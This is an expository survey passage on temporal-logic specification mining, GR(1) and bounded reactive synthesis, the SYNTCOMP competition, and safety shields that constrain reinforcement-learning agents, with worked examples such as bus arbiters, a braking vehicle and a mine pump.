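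The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with the number of blanks. A log with 260 different events gives about 67,000 formulas for two blanks and over 17 million for three. On 20 traces of 10,000 events each, with 260 different events, Texada took about 10 seconds and Perracotta took 1.4 seconds.

Lemieux and colleagues also measured how well a log supports a rule. Suppose a log contains three guest logins, and an authorisation follows only the first two. The rule that every guest login leads to an authorisation has a confidence of 2/3. They counted only steps at which the rule could have failed, because otherwise a long log without guest logins would seem to support it strongly. A user can accept rules with a confidence slightly below 1, so a few faulty runs do not eliminate a correct rule.

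In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh analysed five one-minute logs of a program for the dining philosophers problem. The program's five threads represent philosophers who sit around a table and share a chopstick with each neighbour, so neighbours can never eat at the same time. Texada found this rule for every pair of neighbours using the template G(x → ¬y), which means that whenever x is true, y is false. Using F(x ∧ y), which means that x and y are both true at some point, it found that every pair of non-neighbours ate at the same time at least once in each log. Each search took less than 0.05 seconds.

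### Thresholds and time bounds

In parametric STL, the engineer fixes the form of an STL formula and leaves some thresholds and time bounds as parameters. An algorithm then chooses parameter values that fit the recorded signals. For example, we can replace two numbers in Maler and Ničković's requirement with parameters c and τ, so that after each trigger, |x| must drop below c within τ time units and stay there for at least 300.

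Raising c or τ can only make this formula easier to satisfy. For a given c, the algorithm can therefore find the smallest suitable τ by repeatedly halving the interval between a value that fits all the recordings and one that does not. Suppose this gives τ = 450 for c = 1 and τ = 550 for c = 0.5. Neither formula implies the other, so the engineer has to decide whether settling early or settling closely matters more.

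The algorithm looks for the smallest values of c and τ because very large ones would fit any recording. But the smallest τ is only the slowest settling time recorded, so a later run that takes 451 time units would violate the rule even if nothing was wrong with it. Recordings of faulty runs show how far the engineer can safely relax the bound. Bathie and colleagues mention case studies on an automobile transmission controller and on engine airpath control, as well as later methods that search for the form of the formula in addition to its parameter values.

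### Accidents and bugs

More varied tests remove some accidental rules, but the tests may all share a pattern that nobody notices. Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on 87 traces of a stack, a data structure in which "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the latest one. One rule it returned was that a pop always comes before the first push. This held in every trace, although it makes little sense to remove an item before adding one. A further search showed that a check for an empty stack came immediately after every call to pop, which suggested that the code guards against this case. The rule describes how the recorded runs used the stack, and a correct program could break it by pushing first.

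Bugs in the recorded runs cause a different problem, because a miner that requires rules to hold in every run rejects a correct rule if a single faulty run violates it. Yang (2005) noted that earlier work missed important properties when the traces came from buggy programs. Frequencies and confidence thresholds help if faults are rare, but they also discard rare but legitimate behaviour, such as the private protocols of the three X11 programs.

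Frequencies cannot reveal a fault that occurs in every run. If a programming mistake makes an arbiter always serve client 1 first when both clients make requests together, every log will support the rule G((r1 ∧ r2) → (¬g2 U g1)), and a miner will return it with full confidence. The logs would look the same if the designer had wanted client 1 to have priority.

Someone who knows the design can recognise such a rule as a mistake, and several uses of mining depend on this. Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) report in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* that engineers compare mined rules with the original specification to find missing behaviour, design errors or malicious code. Lemieux and Beschastnikh say that Texada was useful in their examples because they had a precise idea of which rules they were looking for, and that without one it can be difficult to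 tell correct invariants from incorrect ones. From 2018 on, researchers also developed methods that need no template, most of which rely on labelled bad runs to rule out formulas that are too permissive.

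## Synthesis made practical, 2006 to 2026

Computing a controller from an LTL formula can take doubly exponential time. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar avoided this by restricting the logic to a fragment they named generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Engineers can express many common rules in GR(1), and the synthesis algorithm never has to make an automaton deterministic.

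### The GR(1) form

A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must then give. Each side has three kinds of condition. Initial conditions apply at step 0, safety conditions restrict how the signals may change from one step to the next, and recurrence conditions require something to be true infinitely often. The recurrence conditions form an implication, which Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, write as

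(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pm) → (G F q1 ∧ … ∧ G F qn),

where each p and q is a combination of basic facts without temporal operators.

Pnueli's handshake arbiter, in which a client keeps its request up until it gets a grant, fits this form well. With i standing for client 1 or 2, the specification is:

| Condition | Clients (assumptions) | Arbiter (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | ri is low | gi is low |
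| Safety | If ri and gi differ, ri keeps its value at the next step | g1 and g2 are never both high; if ri and gi agree, gi keeps its value at the next step |
| Recurrence | G F ¬(ri ∧ gi) | G F (ri ↔ gi) |

The clients' recurrence condition is the assumption that was missing from the earlier version. It means that no client holds the bus forever.

The response rule G(r1 → F g1) does not have this form, but an engineer can still use it by adding a variable that records whether client 1 has an open request, writing safety conditions that update the variable, and requiring the variable to be false infinitely often. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), which describes a specification language based on GR(1), reports that GR(1) covers most well-known LTL specification patterns. GR(1) cannot express every combination of separate implications, such as "if p1 recurs then q1 recurs, and if p2 recurs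 then q2 recurs".

Maoz and Ringert also read a specification more strictly than a plain "assumptions imply guarantees". The arbiter must obey its safety conditions at every step for as long as the clients have obeyed theirs. The plain implication would let the arbiter raise both grants at one step if it could make the clients break an assumption later.

### Three nested fixed points

The algorithm looks for the states from which the controller can win, where a state assigns a value to every signal. The handshake has 12 states that respect mutual exclusion. The basic operation is one round of the backward search used for other games. It takes a set of states S and returns ◯S, the set of all states from which the controller can force the next state into S.

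One guarantee is that r2 and g2 agree infinitely often. They already agree in 6 of the 12 states, and in 5 more the arbiter can make them agree at the next step by changing g2. In the remaining state, client 1 has the bus and client 2 is waiting. The arbiter may not withdraw g1 while r1 is high, so it must wait. If client 1 eventually lowers its request, the arbiter can give the bus to client 2. If it never does, r1 and g1 both stay high, which breaks the clients' recurrence assumption, so the arbiter still satisfies the specification.

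The full algorithm makes this argument for every guarantee and every assumption. It computes fixed points, which are sets that stop changing when the algorithm repeats an operation on them. For guarantee qj, the winning set Wj satisfies

Wj = μY. ⋃i νX. (qj ∧ ◯Wj+1) ∨ ◯Y ∨ (¬pi ∧ ◯X),

where the guarantee after the last one is the first again. The symbol ν means that the algorithm starts with all states and removes those that fail the condition, and μ means that it starts with none and adds those that meet it. The innermost set X contains states where the controller can wait while pi stays false. The middle set Y grows in layers, each one step or one wait further from the goal. The outermost fixed point is over the sets Wj themselves. They start with all states and shrink until the controller can reach each goal from every remaining state and then go on to the next.

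The controller derived from the layers tracks which guarantee it is working on, moves to a lower layer whenever it can, and otherwise waits. When it reaches the goal, it switches to the next guarantee.

Bloem and colleagues give a bound of O(mnN²) on the number of steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n the number of guarantees and N the number of states. This is polynomial in N, but N is exponential in the number of variables. Adding one variable doubles N and so quadruples the bound, and adding ten multiplies the bound by about a million. Each step operates on a whole set of states. Tools store these sets as binary decision diagrams, which can describe an enormous set compactly if it has a regular structure but can also become too large to handle.

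GR(1) avoids the two exponentials of LTL synthesis partly because the engineer writes each rule in an already deterministic form. Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like an undue burden, but argue that assumptions and guarantees are often lists of simple properties that are easy to write this way. They support this with two industrial designs.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

One of the designs was an arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB, a standard bus that connects the components of a chip, and the other was a buffer from an IBM tutorial. Bloem, Jobstmann, Piterman, Pnueli and others published the arbiter case study in 2007. According to Bloem and colleagues, earlier work had only synthesised toy examples such as elevator and traffic-light controllers.

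The standard allows up to 16 masters, the components that can start a transfer on the bus. Each master has one signal to request the bus, one to ask for a lock on it and one to receive a grant. With 16 masters, these signals alone give 48 variables and 2^48, or about 280 trillion, combinations. An algorithm that visited states one by one could not finish in a reasonable time, so the method depends on the decision diagrams. Bloem and colleagues describe the arbiter as a realistic industrial specification of modest size and the synthesis as relatively efficient.

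The bus arbiter became a standard test. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, wrote a more complete and more compact specification than the first, which had left out part of the bus standard. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) applied Slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, to the same bus and found that the tool had to reorder the variables in its decision diagrams during synthesis.

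### Bounding the controller instead

Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, accepts any LTL formula and limits the number of states in the controller. The tool uses a constraint solver to check whether any controller within that limit satisfies the formula. If none does, the tool raises the limit by one state and checks again.

The solver must choose the controller's outputs and transitions and prove them correct for every input. The tool therefore builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the negation of the formula. For the response rule, this automaton can move to an accepting state at any request of client 1 and stay there until a grant arrives. A run that stays there forever corresponds to a request that is never granted. The controller is correct if no run of the automaton on the controller's executions visits accepting states infinitely often.

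To prove this, the solver assigns a number to every reachable pair of a controller state and an automaton state. The number must never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. Because there are finitely many pairs, any violation would contain a loop through an accepting state. Such a loop is impossible, because the number would have to rise and then fall back to its starting value. The whole problem, including the choice of numbers, becomes a finite set of constraints, and the method never makes an automaton deterministic.

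For the original arbiter's mutual exclusion and response rules, the solver finds no controller with one state. Such a controller always produces the same output for the same inputs, so if both clients make requests at every step, one of them never gets a grant. With two states the solver succeeds, and one possible result is the arbiter that alternates grants between the clients regardless of their requests.

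The worst case remains doubly exponential, because some formulas need a controller that large. But if a small controller exists, the search finds it early. For an unrealizable formula, the search would run to the theoretical limit, so tools also search for a machine that acts as the environment and defeats every controller. *Lazy Synthesis* (2012) speeds up the search by starting with few constraints and adding more only to rule out incorrect candidates. On the AMBA bus, it produced significantly smaller arbiters than the usual method, which imposes all the constraints at once. In 2011, Bloem and colleagues still considered the methods for full LTL, including bounded synthesis, very restricted in the size of system they could handle.

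### When no controller exists

If a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. It determines each input from the outputs so far, so that every controller violates the specification. If the engineer forgets the recurrence assumption for the handshake, a simple counterstrategy is for both clients to raise their requests and never lower them.

An engineer who sees this counterstrategy can probably work out the missing assumption. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann showed in 2008 how to compute one from the game. They wanted an assumption that restricts only the environment and is as weak as possible. Their algorithm first removes a smallest set of environment moves after which the controller could not succeed even with the environment's help. For an arbiter that must grant each request at the next step, these are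 the moves in which both clients request at once.

In the handshake, no such moves exist, so the algorithm goes on to its second stage, where it picks some of the environment's moves and assumes that they are fair. This means that if the play keeps returning to a position, the environment takes the fair move from it infinitely often. It is enough to assume that client 1's release of the bus is fair in the state where client 2 is waiting, and that client 2's release is fair in the state where client 1 is waiting. This assumption is weaker than the one in the table, because it lets a client keep the bus forever if nobody else wants it. Finding a smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so Chatterjee and colleagues settle for a set from which no single move can be dropped.

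Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Sanjit Seshia combined counterstrategies with templates in 2011, much as specification miners use templates on logs. Their method fills in a template such as G F p to find a formula that the counterstrategy violates, then adds this formula as an assumption to exclude the counterstrategy. It tries synthesis again and repeats the process if it gets another counterstrategy. An engineer can read the resulting formulas, whereas a list of fair moves in a large game can be hard to interpret.

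Components of a system need assumptions about each other, and these can be circular. Suppose component A must act infinitely often if B does, and B must act infinitely often if A does. Then both can do nothing forever without breaking either rule. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* constructs assumptions that let components cooperate, and proves that GR(1) assumptions of this kind are insufficient in some games because of such circular dependencies.

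### Assumptions that empty the guarantee

Any specification becomes realizable if the engineer adds an assumption that is always false, because the controller has to meet its guarantees only when the assumptions hold. A tool can detect this case by checking whether the assumptions can all hold together. It is harder to notice an assumption that the environment can satisfy only if the controller allows it.

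In the handshake's counterstrategy, for example, client 1 never lowers its request, so a template search could propose the assumption G F ¬r1, "client 1 is infinitely often without a request". This assumption makes the specification realizable, but it lets the arbiter win by never serving client 1. Client 1 must keep its request up until it gets a grant, so if it ever makes a request, the request stays up forever and the assumption is false. The assumption G F ¬(r1 ∧ g1) also excludes the counterstrategy, but it does not have this flaw, because an arbiter that withholds the grant makes it true.

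Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that existing tools regularly produce controllers of this sort. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with two rows of three cells, separated by walls except in the middle. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, assuming the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often. The researchers expected the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then move on. Slugs, one of the existing tools, instead returned a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved up, drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can then never reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot has no further obligations.

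Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring that, after any finite history, the environment can still satisfy its recurrence assumptions. This rules out both the parked robot and the arbiter that ignores client 1. This requirement cannot be written as another GR(1) rule, because it concerns what could still happen as well as what does happen in a single trace. They therefore changed the algorithm, which now has four nested fixed points instead of three but the same asymptotic complexity, quadratic in the number of states.

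This condition protects only the assumptions, so a controller can still exploit a missing guarantee. Maoz and Ringert specified a Lego forklift with five requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, handling cargo only at stations and always continuing to deliver. The synthesised controller once tried to lift cargo when already loaded, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. No requirement forbade this, so they added a guarantee that the forklift never lifts when loaded and never drops when empty. Engineers usually discover such omissions by running the controller, but *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) explores inferring the rules from recorded behaviour instead.

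### The synthesis competition

By the early 2010s there were many synthesis algorithms but few shared tests. Researchers founded the annual Reactive Synthesis Competition, SYNTCOMP, in 2014 to encourage tools that scale and are easy to use. At first it covered only safety specifications. It added an LTL track in 2016, when three tools entered that track and six entered the safety track (Tentrup, Brenguier and colleagues, 2016).

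*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's rules. A tool has an hour per problem to decide whether the specification is realizable, and may also have to produce a circuit if it is. The organisers run a model checker on every circuit and disqualify a tool that gives a wrong answer. A second ranking rewards circuits with few gates.

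Strix, which appeared in 2018, won the LTL tracks every year until its developers stopped entering it in 2023. It returned to the classical method of using a deterministic automaton, which many researchers had tried to avoid. This became feasible because newer translations produce much smaller automata than Safra's construction and label each state with formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied. A program can compute a state's successors from its label alone, without building the rest of the automaton. Strix uses this to build the game piece by piece, and it stops once the part it has built determines the winner. It can therefore handle an automaton with billions of states if a winning strategy visits only a few hundred of them.

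Its main rival, ltlsynt, is part of the automata library Spot. It relies on highly optimised automaton constructions and on shortcuts, such as first checking whether an obvious strategy wins.

*SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) still builds the game piece by piece, but uses machine learning to decide which piece to build next. Its model uses the labels on the states to predict which moves are likely to win. A bad prediction slows the tool down but cannot produce a wrong controller, because an exact algorithm still solves the part of the game built so far. SemML won the LTL realizability track in 2024.

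In 2025 the two leading tools performed almost equally. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that ltlsynt solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems and SemML solved 1,295. The two-problem difference is weak evidence about the algorithms, because SemML's developers report that new problems in the 2025 set triggered a crash that was trivial to fix.

They released a new version in April 2026. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, compared it with the other tools on 1,585 problems from the 2025 competition, with half an hour for each. The columns show how many problems each tool solved when it had to decide realizability, produce a finite-state machine or produce a circuit:

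| Tool | Realizability | Machine | Circuit | Circuit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML (2025) | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

SemML 2.0's lead of 45 circuits over Strix is more significant than it looks, because only 533 of the problems could separate the tools. Every tool solved another 924 in under ten seconds, and none solved the remaining 128. Most of the improvement over the earlier SemML came from the last stage, where the tool turns a winning strategy into a circuit. SemML 2.0 also returns counterstrategies as machines or circuits. The competition gives no credit for these, but engineers need them to repair an unrealizable specification.

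The organisers scheduled the 2026 competition results for SYNT 2026, a workshop on 25 July. The programme also included *Natural Synthesis*, in which language models solved more of the 2025 problems than either ltlsynt or SemML had.

The quality score gives 2 points to the smallest known circuit and 1 point to a circuit about ten times as large. To find small solutions, SemML 2.0 collects all the moves its game solver has found correct in each state, then looks for a combination that needs few states. Minimizing size is sensible for hardware, where every gate takes up space, but it can favour the alternating arbiter over one that waits for requests.

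Industrial use has lagged behind the tools. Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry had not yet adopted reactive synthesis, though it had adopted model checking, which verifies designs that engineers have written.

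## Shields for learned systems, 2015 to 2026

Reactive synthesis constructs a whole system, so it needs a specification of everything that system should do. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) point out that writing one can be as hard as building the system, and propose synthesising a much smaller component called a shield. The shield changes an existing system's output only when the system would otherwise break one of a few critical safety rules. It depends on these rules and not on how the system works, so it can be used with a system that is too complex to verify or whose supplier keeps the design secret.

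Their first example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

A component that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three rules, much as the alternating arbiter satisfies its own rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning the shield's output may differ from the controller's only when necessary, and as little as possible. The rules then don't have to cover traffic flow, because the original controller still manages it.

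To test the shield, they put two bugs in a controller. The first made it pass green straight from the farm road to the highway at one rare moment, and the second made it turn only the highway red when an emergency vehicle approached. In a test run that triggered both bugs, the shield showed red on both roads at those two steps and left all other outputs unchanged. The shield needs only 5 bits of memory and 41 logic gates, and their tool synthesised it in a fraction of a second.

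After an error, the shield must work out what the controller was meant to do, since this affects which outputs are allowed next. The shield tracks every state that a correct output could have led to and narrows these down as more outputs arrive. It may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If the controller makes another mistake within those steps, the shield enforces the rules from then on without trying to keep its changes small.

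For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose the output must be A forever or B forever, and the system starts with C. The shield has to replace C with A or B. If it picks A and the system then outputs B at every step, the shield has to override it forever because of a single mistake.

Bloem and colleagues also tested sets of rules for the AMBA bus arbiter. The three smallest sets took 0.1 seconds each, one set of four rules took 242 seconds, and runs on three other sets had not finished after an hour. The researchers expect these long running times to matter little in practice because most systems have only a few critical rules.

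### The safety game

An algorithm computes a shield from two automata. The first, a safety automaton, enters an error state as soon as the trace breaks the rule. The second, an abstract model of the environment, describes how the environment can respond to each action. Together they define a game in which the environment picks a response that the model allows and the system picks an action. The system wins if the safety automaton never enters the error state.

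Suppose a vehicle is at distance d from a wall and has speed v, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step it can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, which changes v by at most 1, and it then moves v units closer to the wall. It crashes if d falls below 0.

The algorithm starts with all states that do not break the rule, here those with d ≥ 0. It then deletes every state that has no action certain to lead to one of the remaining states. It repeats this step until no more states meet this condition.

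In the state (d = 0, v = 2), the vehicle has reached the wall but has not crashed. Even if it brakes, v only falls to 1 and d becomes −1, so the state is lost and the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm keeps (0, 1), where the vehicle can still stop, and (1, 2), where braking leads to (0, 1). The second pass deletes nothing, so (0, 2) is the only lost state.

If the top speed were 3, the second pass would delete another state, (2, 3). Braking there leads to (0, 2), so the algorithm can identify (2, 3) as lost only after deleting (0, 2).

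The states that remain form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the vehicle inside it. For each state, the table lists the speeds that the shield allows at the next step:

| Distance | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0 | 0 | lost |
| d = 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| d = 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| d ≥ 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

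At (2, 1), the shield must forbid accelerating because it leads to (0, 2). A check that blocked only immediate crashes would allow it, and the vehicle would crash one step later.

If the environment is uncertain, an action must be safe for every response that the model allows. Suppose the road may be wet, and a moving vehicle can slide one unit further than its speed. The state (1, 2) is also lost, because the vehicle can move two units even if it brakes to speed 1. The shield allows accelerating from speed 1 to speed 2 only at a distance of at least 5, up from 3 on a dry road.

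### Shielding an agent that learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A penalty for crashing can teach it to avoid crashes, but only after it has crashed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used a shield to keep the agent safe during and after training. The shield enforces the safety rule, and the agent learns everything else from the reward.

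One of their examples is a heated water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve, and each setting must last at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent may close it again. The shield can be built without a model of how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

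A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a different set of actions at each step. If it acts after, it passes on a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. This second kind of shield also works with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Recent rule-checkers for language-model agents also act after the agent chooses an action and before the action is executed.

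Both kinds of shield come from the same winning region. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that a correcting shield only has to select one action from the list, preferably the agent's own choice if it is there.

With a correcting shield, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a correction. The agent can receive a penalty for the unsafe action, or the reward that the replacement earned. It can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one.

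Alshiekh and colleagues tested these options in four settings, and synthesising each shield for which they report a time took 2 seconds or less:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls or, in the larger grid, another moving robot. Shielded agents never broke the rules and tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the agent found the best route only if it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections.
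- **Simulated car.** The car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and did not change the score.
- **Water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both learned the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

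The agent learns faster partly because it can learn about several actions from one correction. An agent that submits three ranked actions can update its estimates for up to four actions.

### Model, observations and rule

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. If an engineer models the road as dry, the shield allows the vehicle to accelerate at (3, 1). If the road is actually wet, the vehicle can then slide to (0, 2), where a crash is unavoidable. The shield construction counts the game as won once the environment does something outside the model, so the shield may then allow any action.

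The shield also needs to know the current state, and on a real vehicle it has to rely on sensors for this. If a sensor reports a distance of 3 when the true distance is 2, the shield allows the fatal acceleration at (2, 1). In the Seaquest test, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

Finally, a shield enforces only the rule that someone wrote down. The vehicle's rule covers only the wall, so the shield would not stop the vehicle from hitting a cyclist.

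In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report that reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shields, although the theory is well developed. They blame a lack of convenient tools and the effort of modelling the environment. Their library, TempestPy, connects shield synthesis to standard training software in Python. It includes a set of grid environments and generates their models automatically. For any other environment, the user must write a model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

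### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that carries even a tiny risk, so it has nothing to allow when no action is completely safe. Probabilistic shields accept some risk. TempestPy defines the risk of an action as the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The user sets a limit, such as 5% within 15 steps, and the shield allows the actions that stay within it. If no action does, it allows the least risky ones.

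Because the limit applies to each decision separately, the risks can add up. If an agent takes ten actions that each have a 5% chance of causing an immediate accident, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Another common type, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields do not guarantee a limit on total risk either.

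They also prove that a shield cannot always keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some acceptable agents. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that is certain to cause an accident, and the total probability of an accident may be at most 0.5. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one room is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not.

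A shield that observes the agent in one room has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it accepts an agent whose accident probability is 1. If it blocks the action in one room, it interferes with an agent that is acceptable because it takes the action only there. With a limit of 0, this conflict does not arise, and the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

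Heck and colleagues therefore aim for "saturated" shields, which keep the total risk within the limit and could not accept any more agents without exceeding it. In the example, one such shield allows the dangerous action only in the left room, and another only in the right room. To approach a saturated shield, they start with the classical shield and go through logs of an agent's decisions. They allow each decision if even the most dangerous agent the new shield would accept stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since allowing one risky decision can use up the risk available for a more useful one.

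They compared the shields on agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. The table shows the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed, with the resulting probability of an accident in brackets:

| Task and risk limit | Classical shield | δ-shield (additive version) | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, 0.1 | 2% (0) | 2% (0) | 20% (0.100) |
| Corridor with a pit, 0.2 | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) |
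| Power management, 0.05 | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 85% (0.050) |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 74% (0.200) |

In power management, the δ-shield blocked nothing, and the risk was almost ten times the limit. In drone delivery, it allowed more actions than the shield built from logs and still stayed within the limit, but it had no guarantee of staying within it. The guarantee for the shield built from logs requires a complete model of the environment with the correct probabilities.

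Heck and colleagues can also build the shield while the agent is running. The shield has to block a new risky decision the first time and can allow it only from the next episode on. If the shield changed during an episode, the total risk could exceed the limit, even though each version would be safe on its own.

### When the shield cannot see the state

If the vehicle's sensor cannot distinguish d = 2 from d = 3, the shield must forbid accelerating from speed 1 at both distances. In general, the shield must track all states consistent with the actions and observations so far, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. A model with n states has 2^n − 1 possible such sets, which is more than a million for 20 states.

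Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the computation a shield requires by dividing the environment into parts and computing a separate shield for each. In one example, they divide a grid into four quadrants. The model of each quadrant includes the cells just outside it that the agent can reach in one move, so its shield can check whether leaving the quadrant is safe. They computed shields this way for environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

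Their shields need a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. Such a model is much easier to obtain than one with exact probabilities. But if it leaves out a possible transition, the shield may allow an unsafe action. For a rule that only forbids certain states, adding an impossible transition does less harm, since it can only make the shield more restrictive.

### Infinite state spaces

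Distances, speeds and temperatures can take infinitely many values, so an extension of LTL called LTL modulo theories replaces atomic propositions with comparisons such as x < 2. An algorithm can translate some kinds of specification in this logic into ordinary LTL without changing whether they are realizable. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) report in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* that such specifications are often unrealizable, which means no shield exists. Because a complete counterstrategy for the environment can be hard to understand, they look for a short one.

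In one example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield chooses an integer y. The rule is G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)). The environment can win by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, the first choice requires y > 1 and the second requires y < 2, and no integer satisfies both. From this, an engineer can see that allowing the shield to use fractions would fix the problem, because it could then satisfy the rule by always choosing y = 1.5.

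A solver finds such explanations by searching for a sequence of k environment values that breaks the rule whatever the shield does. It starts with k = 1 and increases k if it finds none. Finding such a sequence proves that the specification is unrealizable. If the solver finds none, the environment may still have a winning strategy that takes longer or depends on the shield's earlier outputs, so Rodríguez and colleagues also search for strategies that react to those outputs.

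Robots often have to do something by a deadline as well as avoid danger. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce such tasks, written in STL, throughout training. For example, a drone may have to visit a charging station on a moving vehicle before its battery runs out. Their method computes how much time the drone can spare in the worst case and corrects its movements as this margin shrinks.

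Suppose the charger is 10 metres away and can move at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the deadline is in 20 seconds. By then the charger could be 20 metres away. If the drone can fly at 2 metres per second and the wind can slow it by at most 0.5, it needs 20 / 1.5, or about 13.3 seconds, to get there, so it can explore for another 6.7 seconds. The guarantee depends on knowing the maximum speeds and disturbance, and on a simple model in which the drone can immediately move in any direction. Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in simulations.

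### Repairing the assumptions during operation

A shield loses its guarantee if the environment violates the model. When no model is available, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* infers an automaton while the agent runs. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods typically give strong guarantees only once the inferred model is accurate enough. They instead start with a GR(1) specification and repair it when one of its assumptions about the environment fails.

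One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must be on at the step after the water is high, and off at the step after a sensor detects methane, because the pump could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step, so the shield has no action to allow.

A monitor detects the violated assumption and pauses the agent. A learning program then weakens the assumption to fit what has just happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the specification is still realizable. If it is not, the tool returns a counterstrategy, which the learning program uses to weaken the guarantees until a shield exists again. For the mine, the learning program drops the assumption and requires the pump to run only if the water is high and there is no methane. Pausing the agent works in a simulation,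 but in a real mine the water would keep rising during the pause.

Allowing the pump to run when there is methane could also have made the specification realizable. Georgescu and colleagues rejected this because an explosion is highly dangerous, but the original formulas do not give either rule priority. An automatic repair can find a realizable set of rules, but someone has to supply this priority for it to be the right set.

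The agent's reward depended on changing electricity prices, among other things. Georgescu and colleagues trained it with the original assumption in force, and then tested it in an environment that sometimes violated this assumption. The table shows the test results, with success measured against the repaired rules:

| Controller | Success | Reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised from the original rules | 0% | −821 |
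| Synthesised from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The controller synthesised from the repaired rules is safe but expensive to run, because it follows one fixed strategy regardless of the price of electricity. The adaptive shield lets the agent pump when electricity is cheap.

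Georgescu and colleagues also added a liveness rule to the mine specification requiring that high water eventually clear. The specification is then unrealizable if methane can be present forever, so they added the assumption that methane is absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. Because this is a liveness assumption, a monitor can never detect a violation and can only warn after a long wait.

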